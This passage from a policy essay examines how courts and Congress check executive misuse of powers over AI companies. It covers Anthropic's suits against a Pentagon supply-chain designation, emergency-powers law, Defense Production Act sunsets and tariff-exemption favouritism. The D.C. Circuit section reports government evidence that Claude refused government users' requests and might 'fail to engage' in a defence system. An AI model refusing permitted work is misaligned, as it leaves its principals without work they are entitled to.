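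A test this lenient is unlikely to protect an AI company. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued in support of Anthropic that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation lacked an intelligible principle, but the designation survived. Courts also give the government more latitude in foreign affairs. In *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), a year after striking down the two domestic powers, the Court let President Roosevelt decide whether to ban arms sales to two countries at war in South America. Export controls on AI models resemble that ban much more than they resemble the poultry code.

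Scholars disagree about whether the Constitution originally limited delegation at all. In *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), the law professors Julian Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argue that it did not, and that the founders thought a legislature could authorise others to make rules as long as it did not give its power away permanently. They point to broad grants of power by the earliest Congresses, such as a 1794 law that let President Washington stop all ships from leaving American ports whenever, "in his opinion", public safety required it.

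Ilan Wurman, another law professor, replies in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) that the evidence better supports a real limit on delegation. He relies partly on a 1791 debate in which House members objected that letting the president choose postal routes would give him legislative power. The House refused to give him that choice. Mortenson and Bagley answer that the members had other reasons, including wanting routes in their own districts.

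The 1794 law is less helpful to a modern president than it first appears, because Washington could impose an embargo only while Congress was away, and any embargo lapsed fifteen days after Congress met again. Those limits resemble the ones that Ackerman and others now propose for emergency powers. Even if the founders accepted broad delegation, in this law they also put a time limit on its use.

### The tariff case

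A more promising argument is that Congress could delegate the power but has not done so. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance, which is partly why Mark and Scher want a new law before any agency licenses AI models.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the president impose tariffs. In 2025 President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. Two makers of educational toys sued. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs, and Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax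 them. He added that Congress delegates its tariff power explicitly and with limits, and that no earlier president had found that power in IEEPA in nearly fifty years.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it and refused to make an exception for emergencies, reasoning that emergency powers tend to produce more emergencies. Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute's words was enough. Only half the majority therefore used the doctrine to strike down the tariffs, though Rozenshtein wrote soon afterwards that the Court had done so.

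Justice Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, and noted that a court had upheld President Nixon's 10% surcharge of 1971 under IEEPA's predecessor. He found it odd that Congress would let a president block every import from a country but not impose a $1 tariff on one. He also thought the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress usually means to give presidents room to deal with threats it cannot foresee. Thomas added that Congress may freely delegate its power over foreign commerce, because the limits on delegation protect only core rights to life, liberty and property.

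An AI company could make good use of the tariff ruling. Like the tariffs, the June order against Anthropic rested on a new reading of an existing statute, which treated answering a foreigner's prompt as an export. But the government would have a stronger case than it had on tariffs. The Export Control Reform Act is explicitly about controlling technology, and Harvard Law Review notes that Congress appears to have accepted the Commerce Department's long-standing deemed-export rule. Restricting two models for eighteen days is also a much smaller matter than taxing most of the country's imports. A company that relied mainly on the major questions doctrine might find only three justices willing to apply it to national security, so it would do better to argue that the statute's wording does not cover the order.

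Winning such a case does not always end the policy. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a new worldwide tariff under a 1974 trade law, though that law capped the rate and required Congress to approve any extension beyond 150 days. An administration that lost on the export letter could also look for another statute.

Froomkin argues that the Court is replacing its demand for good reasons with limits set in advance. In Froomkin's view, these limits deprive Congress of the benefit of expert discretion without restoring its control. *Learning Resources* only partly supports this account, because the decision did return a power to Congress. But the justices did not need to decide whether Trump's emergencies were real, and a judge who checks only the scope of a power will not notice when an official uses it against a critic.

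### Orders beyond ordinary review

Congress has made export controls especially hard to challenge in court by exempting them, in section 4821 of Title 50, from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that an order is *ultra vires*, or beyond the official's legal powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. The challenger must show that the agency acted entirely outside its powers and violated a specific statutory prohibition.

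Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that answering a prompt is not an export. In an ordinary case the company would win, because since 2024 judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means rather than defer to the agency. But the Supreme Court based that duty on the Administrative Procedure Act, so it may not help a company that the Act doesn't protect. Under the *ultra vires* test, the judge could find the department's reading unconvincing and still uphold the order, because the order would fail only if it defied a clear command in the statute.

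Constitutional claims can still be brought despite the exemption, and one has succeeded against export controls before. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government required an export licence. A district court agreed in 1996 that his code was speech. Mark and Scher warn that the case set no binding precedent, and they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The case is still awkward for Emil Michael, who in October cited the old limits on exporting encryption to justify using export controls on AI companies.

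Companies can also claim that the government denied them due process, meaning notice of the case against them and a fair chance to answer it. In 2012 Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company, bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, found a security risk, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure, and that it had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

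The same rule would help an AI developer. Amazon's report on Fable 5 came from a private company and may have contained nothing classified, so Anthropic could have demanded to see the evidence the department relied on. But *Ralls* does not require the government to disclose classified evidence. It gives a company a chance to change the official's mind, but does not guarantee that a judge will reconsider the decision. Ralls Corporation waited nearly 22 months for its ruling and settled the following year.

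### How far judges defer

Even when judges can review a security decision, they often accept the government's account of the danger. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast on the military's word that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal. Researchers later found that government lawyers had withheld evidence against that claim, and a court overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983.

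In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court called *Korematsu* gravely wrong but upheld, by five to four, Trump's ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. The majority considered his hostile statements about Muslims and asked whether the policy could still plausibly serve a legitimate security purpose. An official who had a grudge against an AI company but could cite a real jailbreak would probably pass such a lenient test.

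In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. The justices accepted the government's prediction that China might exploit users' data, without relying on the government's secret evidence. The case supports a sudden executive order less than it supports a limited emergency statute, because Congress had investigated the app, written the law and given the company 270 days to comply.

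### Proving a bad motive

Some legal claims deal directly with favouritism because they depend on why the official acted. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something harmful enough to discourage such speech, and that the speech was a reason for that action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

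Officials may not evade this rule by pressuring a third party. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had offered to be lenient about an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this would be unlawful coercion if true. The ruling could matter to AI companies, since officials often act through requests and threats. If an official told a cloud provider to drop a developer whose founder had criticised the president, the developer would have a strong claim. The claim would be weaker if the official had asked only for the withdrawal of a dangerous model, because refusing to withdraw a product is not obviously speech.

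*Vullo* also shows that a company may gain little from winning. In 2025 an appeals court held that the regulator was immune from damages for threats she allegedly made in 2018, because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

Judges can also reject an official explanation as a pretext. When Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, he said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the explanation was "contrived" and sent the matter back. The government then dropped the question, partly because it had to print the forms.

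The challengers had advantages that an AI company may lack. They obtained internal emails, the courts could apply the Administrative Procedure Act, and the government had not yet sent the question to anyone. An official acting under export law does not have to meet the Act's requirement to give genuine reasons, and the order takes effect the evening it is issued.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's challenges to the supply-chain designation tested several of these checks at once. The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the company had to sue in different courts. Both cases began on 9 March 2026.

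Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case covered the designation under section 3252 of Title 10, Trump's instruction to every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of those three actions.

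The memorandum held up poorly under scrutiny. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could reach into its models after delivery, but it backed away from that claim in court and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press. Lin thought the officials' conduct contradicted even this argument, because they had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national defence days before the designation and kept negotiating with it afterwards. Before 2 March, the department had recorded no supply-chain risk from the company, which had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

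Lin found that the government had retaliated unlawfully, denied Anthropic due process, breached the statute and made an arbitrary decision. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban on contractors' unrelated business. Anthropic lost only a separate claim about the president's constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with Lin that citing national security should not end judicial review. But Thayer, who supported the government in the Washington case, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. That uncertainty supports choosing another supplier, which Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not support the ban on contractors' private dealings.

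By contrast, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the order as quoted by MeriTalk, against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the dispute.

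On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the opinion. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The Supply Chain Security Act instead covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add a harmful function to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive is irrelevant.

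Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it. Few people, for example, would think a park's rule against anyone who may "steal, vandalise or otherwise interfere with" the flowers covers its gardener. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in this law after writing "an adversary" in the other. But its reading has no obvious limit, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the designation depends on which supplier the secretary decides to distrust.

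Katsas also relied on evidence that Claude had refused government users' requests, and on a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". That fear is serious if Claude helps to run such a system, but the refusals may be weaker evidence for it. The refusal the government stressed in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one built for national-security work, and Anthropic had fixed the problem.

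The two courts disagree most directly about motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered harm, but found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The different scope of the two measures explains some of the disagreement, since a failed contract is a more natural reason to exclude Claude from Pentagon work than to ban contractors' unrelated business. But the same officials took both measures in the same week, and a company in Anthropic's position often refuses a term and publicly explains why at the same time.

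The judges also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw no need to act before hearing the company, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that the war justified hearing it only afterwards. Anthropic (2026) notes in its brief that it received the written determination on 19 March, sixteen days after it was dated and ten days after the company sued. The department allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Replacing software takes time, but if the department could keep using Claude for months, it could probably have taken a few days to hear from Anthropic first.

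Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that it did not cover an American company openly building safety limits into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,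 expects the D.C. Circuit to do so because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* later recorded a permanent injunction there and no further action.

For now, Anthropic's victory protects it from the broadest measures but does not prevent its exclusion from Pentagon work. The aircraft manufacturer that uses Claude to draft catering contracts can probably keep using it for business unrelated to the government. Whether it can do so when the catering supports a Pentagon project is less certain. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that contractors will have to judge such administrative uses case by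 case. A cautious manufacturer might drop Claude altogether, and the government would then achieve through commercial pressure some of what Lin had forbidden it to order.

### Relief that arrives in time

Courts can move quickly against the executive. In 2017, a federal judge suspended Trump's first travel ban a week after he signed it, and the Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills after eight weeks. But their record in economic and security cases is mixed.

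| Government action | First order against it | Latest main ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | Seizure ended |
| Order to Ralls to sell, 2012 | None before the appeal ruling | Nearly 22 months | Right to see unclassified evidence |
| IEEPA tariffs, 2025 | Under 4 months, but suspended during the appeal | About a year | Tariffs unlawful |
| Anthropic designation and related bans, California | 4 weeks | 6 months | Measures set aside |
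| Anthropic designation, D.C. Circuit | None | Under 7 months | Designation upheld |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | None | None | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The importers who won the tariff case could seek refunds because the government had their money. An AI company that loses customers cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to claim damages for the lost business, because the Act lets people sue the government only for relief "other than money damages". Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. If the full court eventually rules in Anthropic's favour, the company will probably be unable to recover the value of any contracts it lost.

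Judges therefore seem able to prevent much of the damage when an order is public, ordinary review applies and the company is willing to sue at once. Anthropic's case met those conditions, and Lin first ruled 17 days after the company sued. Where Congress has removed ordinary review, or the government can cite a war, courts are more likely to correct a misuse late or leave it in place. They may never see a threat made in private, because a company that gives in has nothing to challenge.

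Even a court as quick as Lin's would have given Anthropic little relief from the June export order. If Anthropic had sued on the evening the letter arrived and won 17 days later, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before Lutnick withdrew the order.

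## Whether Congress can take a delegated power back

If judges defer to an official or rule too late, Congress can repeal the power he misused, but repeal usually takes far more votes than the original grant did. For example, a law letting the Commerce Secretary order AI models offline would need a simple majority in each chamber, which is 218 representatives and 51 senators if everyone votes. (In the Senate, supporters usually also need 60 votes to end debate.) It would also need the president's signature, but presidents seldom refuse new powers. If a secretary later used the power against a critic and both chambers voted to repeal it, a president who wanted to keep the power could veto the repeal. Congress could override him only with two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators could preserve the power even if everyone else in Congress wanted to end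 it.

When the Supreme Court heard the tariff case in November 2025, Justice Neil Gorsuch called the delegation of power to the president a "one-way ratchet". Congress has tried two ways around this. The National Emergencies Act gives legislators a quick vote to end an emergency, but the president can now veto the result. The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, so its powers lapse even if the president objects.

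### Voting to end an emergency

By the mid-1970s, four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest being Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to bring such declarations under control. *Fact Sheet Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, from the watchdog group POGO, lists three main safeguards. An emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it, and Congress would consider every six months whether to end it. Congress could also end it at any time by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. This "legislative veto" let Congress withdraw the power with simple majorities.

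The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto by seven to two in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed his student visa, and the House of Representatives had used a legislative veto to reverse that decision. The Court held that the House had in effect made law, which requires the approval of both chambers and a chance for the president to veto. Justice White warned in dissent that nearly two hundred statutes contained legislative vetoes. Without them, he thought, Congress would have to choose between refusing to delegate and handing its law-making to the executive.

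In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The president therefore kept the emergency powers without their main limit. An AI statute could guard against this by ending the delegated power if a court strikes down its limits.

The new procedure had its first serious test in 2019, when Congress gave President Trump much less money for a border wall than he wanted. He declared an emergency to take the rest from military construction funds. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of the required two thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, and POGO records that he vetoed it too. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first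 day in office.

Congress has used the procedure successfully at least once, to end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. Biden signed that resolution, but he had already planned to end the emergency in May.

Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains that the Act's fast-track rules help legislators get a vote on ending an emergency. They let a simple majority in each chamber reach a final vote, so a Senate minority cannot filibuster the resolution. But the House can suspend its own rules. In March 2025 its Republican leaders passed a measure under which the remaining days of the session did not count toward the deadline for voting on a resolution to end Trump's emergency over drugs from Canada, so the deadline never arrived. The House did not pass such a resolution, *H. J. Res. 72* (2026), until 11 February 2026, after the bar on forcing a vote had ended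 and more than a year after Trump declared the emergency.

The six-monthly review is an even weaker check. The law's current text, printed in a manual of the U.S. House of Representatives, requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote". A federal appeals court held in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987) that an emergency continues even if Congress ignores this duty.

### Forty-eight emergencies

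Presidents have had little trouble keeping emergencies in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reported 48 in force in March 2026. The oldest in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter blocked Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. A November 2025 notice extended it into its 47th year.

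Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. A New York Times analysis, reposted in beSpacific's *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions*, found that presidents from Reagan to Biden declared about seven emergencies per four-year term. Trump had declared ten before the end of the first year of his second term.

An emergency declaration unlocks powers that Congress has scattered through other laws. The Brennan Center for Justice has catalogued more than 130 of them, and The Preamble mentions one that waives rules on dumping garbage at sea. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president decides when these powers become available.

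The number of old emergencies overstates how much presidents have abused the power. Most of these emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments or groups, which Congress has often favoured. The Iranian emergency is better described as a long-term foreign policy run under emergency law than as a power presidents refuse to give up. But Congress would find it just as hard to end an AI emergency, even if legislators disagreed with the president who declared it.

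The June order against Anthropic was even harder for Congress to undo, because the Commerce Department did not need a declared emergency to issue it, which left Congress no emergency to end. The Congressional Review Act allows a quick vote against new regulations but excludes rules aimed at particular parties, so it probably would not have covered the order, which was a letter to one company. Congress would have needed to pass an ordinary bill and then, most likely, override a veto with two thirds of both chambers.

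The *Article One Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, would reverse the default for declared emergencies by ending them unless the president renewed them and Congress passed a law approving the renewal. The president would need to win only a simple majority, not the rising majorities Ackerman proposed. The bill would be hard to get past a president whose power it reduces. Congress has more bargaining power when a president is asking for something, so the best place to set an end date for a new AI power is the law that creates it.

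### Letting a power expire

The Defense Production Act has had an end date since 1950. If Congress does not renew it, the president loses most of the powers it grants and cannot use a veto to keep them.

| Power | How Congress can end it | Votes needed if the president objects |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, which have no end date | Pass a new law | Two thirds of both chambers |
| Declared emergency, 1976 to 1983 | Pass a concurrent resolution | A majority in both chambers |
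| Declared emergency, since 1985 | Pass a joint resolution | Two thirds of both chambers |
| Defense Production Act | Wait for the end date | None, if either chamber refuses to renew it |

Congress has taken powers back by letting them expire. The original Act also let the president requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let all of these powers lapse in 1953. If they had been permanent, President Eisenhower could have vetoed a repeal and kept them with the support of a third of either chamber.

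Since then, Congress has mostly renewed the Defense Production Act when it was due to expire. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals, and many were part of larger bills that Congress could hardly refuse to pass. For example, one sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the Act's end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The sentence sits between extensions for food aid and for fees on toxic chemicals, and few legislators would shut down the government to block it.

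A power can also lapse by accident. The Defense Production Act expired during a government shutdown in October 2025, and Congress revived it in November. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not award new contracts with priority status during the gap, though they could arguably still place orders under existing ones. A similar gap in a power to stop dangerous AI models could be much more serious. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the end date well away from its budget deadlines.

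Trump signed the stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so the Act should expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Early in December the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. If the Act's renewal is also put off until March, they could insist on limits on the Act in return for their votes, but they will have no such leverage over the export letter.

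### How far "national defense" has stretched

Congress can narrow the Act at each renewal, but it has more often widened it. Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* traces the definition of national defense from 1950, when it covered the armed forces, atomic energy and related activities. Congress added energy in 1980 and emergency preparedness in 1994. In 2001 Senator Phil Gramm called the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". Congress added critical infrastructure to the definition in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

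The administration used much of that breadth in 2026:

- In March the Energy Department ordered Sable Offshore to restart an oil pipeline in California that state regulators had kept shut after a spill in 2015. Roosevelt Institute's *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (2026) reports that government lawyers had issued an opinion days earlier saying the order could override state law.
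- In April Trump declared coal, gas, oil and the electricity grid essential to national defense. Northey and Marshall (2026), in *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*, describe a coal memo that reaches as far as rail and barge transport.
- The Energy Department set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In October it added $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

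The war with Iran gave the administration a real argument, since armies need fuel and the fighting had disrupted shipments. But the energy research firm ClearView, quoted by Northey and Marshall, thought rising prices explained the timing better than the war did. Experts who spoke to CBS News for *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* doubted that a further $150 million for fuel production would help much, partly because the country already makes more gasoline and diesel than it uses.

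The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) would narrow the compulsory powers in the Defense Production Act. It would change the test for priority orders from "necessary or appropriate" to "necessary", and let the president use the compulsory powers only in response to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but it had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In June, its supporters offered the emergency condition as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). The House passed its defence bill in July, but the Senate's version had not reached the floor by late October (The Legal 500, *Beyond The Midterms*, 2026).

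The condition is weaker than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies himself. He could declare one and order an AI company to accept a contract on the same day. He would not have needed a new declaration for the Sable order, since he had already declared an energy emergency in January 2025. The bill would at least make him identify the emergency publicly and give Congress something to vote on.

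The condition also doesn't cover the part of the Act that funds energy projects. The bill would loosen some controls there by raising the cap on unspent money in the Act's fund from $750 million to $2 billion and dropping a rule that larger purchases and subsidies need an act of Congress. The committee voted unanimously for a bill that would restrict compulsion but make subsidies easier.

### Hearings, reports and money

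Congress can also press officials without repealing anything. After the June order, this pressure produced little beyond a partial explanation from Kessler. Lutnick withdrew the order four days after the deadline that the four House members had set in their letter, but there is no evidence on the record that the letter influenced him.

A letter from four members has no legal force, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and Democrats will run the committees from January. Even a subpoena can take so long to work that an AI company would lose its customers first. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after a court fight and a change of president.

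Reporting duties would take little effort to meet and would help legislators know what to ask about. Congress could require the Commerce Department to send two committees a copy of any letter that restricts an AI model, along with the supporting evidence, within three days. The Defense Production Act requires the president to notify Congress before large loans but lets him waive that duty during an emergency he has declared. Congress should not include a similar waiver in the new requirement, and H.R. 7688 would remove the existing one.

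Conditions on funding have more force, because a president who wants the money has to sign the bill that contains them. The stopgap law that Trump signed in September bars his budget office from finalising new rules on federal grants, according to The Legal 500. Congress could likewise forbid the Commerce Department to spend money enforcing an AI restriction for more than 14 days without publishing its reasons. Legislators could use Kessler's request for more enforcement money as leverage. But such a condition normally lasts only as long as the funding bill, and the ban on finalising grant rules expires with the rest of the stopgap on 11 December. Congress passed up an easier opportunity in 2025, when it gave the Defense Production Act's energy projects $1 billion with no further instructions in the statute. Roll Call attributes the omission to budget rules.

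The incoming Democratic leaders have focused on spending in general. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to chair the House Appropriations Committee, wants to block a proposed rule that she says would give political appointees more control over federal money. Akin also expects her and Senator Patty Murray to demand limits on "pocket rescissions", in which a president asks to cancel funds so late in the year that they expire before Congress responds. These demands do not concern AI directly, but they affect how well a funding condition would work. If the president can decline to spend money Congress wants spent, legislators have less to offer him in return for accepting limits. Democrats will also need 60 Senate votes and Trump's signature for most bills.

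### Could an independent agency hold the power?

If taking a power back is so hard, Congress might prefer to give it to someone the president does not control. For most of the past century that meant an independent commission. Its members served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for a good reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

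On 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, the Court overruled that decision by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court held her protection against removal without cause unconstitutional. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. A commission that could order a model off the market would almost certainly be such an agency, so the president could dismiss a commissioner for refusing to act against a critic's model or for insisting on acting against a friend's.

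The Federal Reserve may be an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her case continues, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. An AI commission could not easily claim the same treatment, because in an earlier order the justices linked the Federal Reserve's position to the history of America's first national banks, and an AI regulator has no comparable history.

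A commission could still be better than a single secretary. Several people would have to vote, they could publish their reasons, and the president would have to fire someone openly to change the result. Supporters of the *Slaughter* ruling would add that voters can hold a president responsible for a shutdown, but not an unelected commissioner. But a commission doesn't guarantee a range of views, since only Republicans remained at the FTC after the 2025 dismissals.

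Congress could also have one body investigate and another issue the order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress and whose head the president cannot dismiss, could check whether the Commerce Department had tested rival models. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), however, the office could not issue or cancel orders itself.

Judges are more independent, since no president can remove them. Under the 1978 law on foreign intelligence surveillance, the government can begin emergency wiretapping at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. The temporary remedy in Anthropic's framework would work much the same way. The surveillance court has approved the great majority of applications, but it usually hears only from the government. An AI company would know about the order against it and could contest it before the judge.

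## How often executive discretion turns into favouritism

How tightly Congress should limit an executive power depends partly on how often officials use such powers to do favours. Showing favouritism requires finding cases that pose the same risk and showing that officials treated them differently along political lines. A donor winning a licence is weak evidence, because the application may have deserved to succeed. It would be stronger evidence if a rival with an equally good application had donated to the other party and been refused.

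Single cases rarely meet this test. No two companies are identical, so officials can nearly always point to some other difference between them. A suspicious sequence of events can also mislead. In April 2025 National Public Radio reported that the White House had shelved a plan to restrict sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at President Trump's Florida club. Nvidia appeared to have bought a favour, but within a week it disclosed that the government had imposed the restriction after all.

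A safer test for favouritism is to compare many decisions made under the same rules and check whether politics predicts the result among otherwise similar applicants. Nobody can do this for frontier AI models, because only a handful of companies make them. The best evidence comes from tariffs, where one office made tens of thousands of similar decisions.

### Exemptions from the China tariffs

In 2018 and 2019 the first Trump administration put tariffs on most imports from China. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exempt particular products. USTR said it would consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether importers could buy the product outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China. USTR alone decided the requests, without a vote in Congress.

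Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, collected 52,747 applications for tariff exemptions and kept the 7,015 that came from publicly traded companies with complete data. The US Trade Representative (USTR) approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. They matched each company with its lobbying and with donations from its political action committee, a fund that passes employees' money to candidates. They used figures from the 2016 election cycle, well before the tariffs, because companies could hardly have donated then to win exemptions.

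They then compared companies while adjusting for size, profits, investment, industry and broad type of product. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies vary) in donations to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points, while the same increase in lobbying raised it by 2.15 points. For a company with $1 billion in assets, one standard deviation is roughly $6,000 in donations to Republicans or $1,750 in donations to Democrats. Donations this small may have worked more as signs of which side a company was on than as payments.

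The most important finding is that donating to Democrats hurt companies. Having friends in the ruling party might help a company for an innocent reason, such as a chance to explain its case to someone who understands it, but that would not explain a penalty for supporting the opposition. Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents, and they believe they are the first to document the punishment.

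Political spending produced an estimated net 94 of USTR's 1,022 approvals. It must have changed more decisions than that, because the refusals it caused cancel out some of the extra approvals. Even so, most applicants who blamed politics for a refusal would have been wrong. Out of 100 requests from companies one step more generous to Democrats than average, USTR would refuse about 89 instead of 85. Politics would explain roughly one in 26 of those refusals, and nobody could tell which from the refusal letters.

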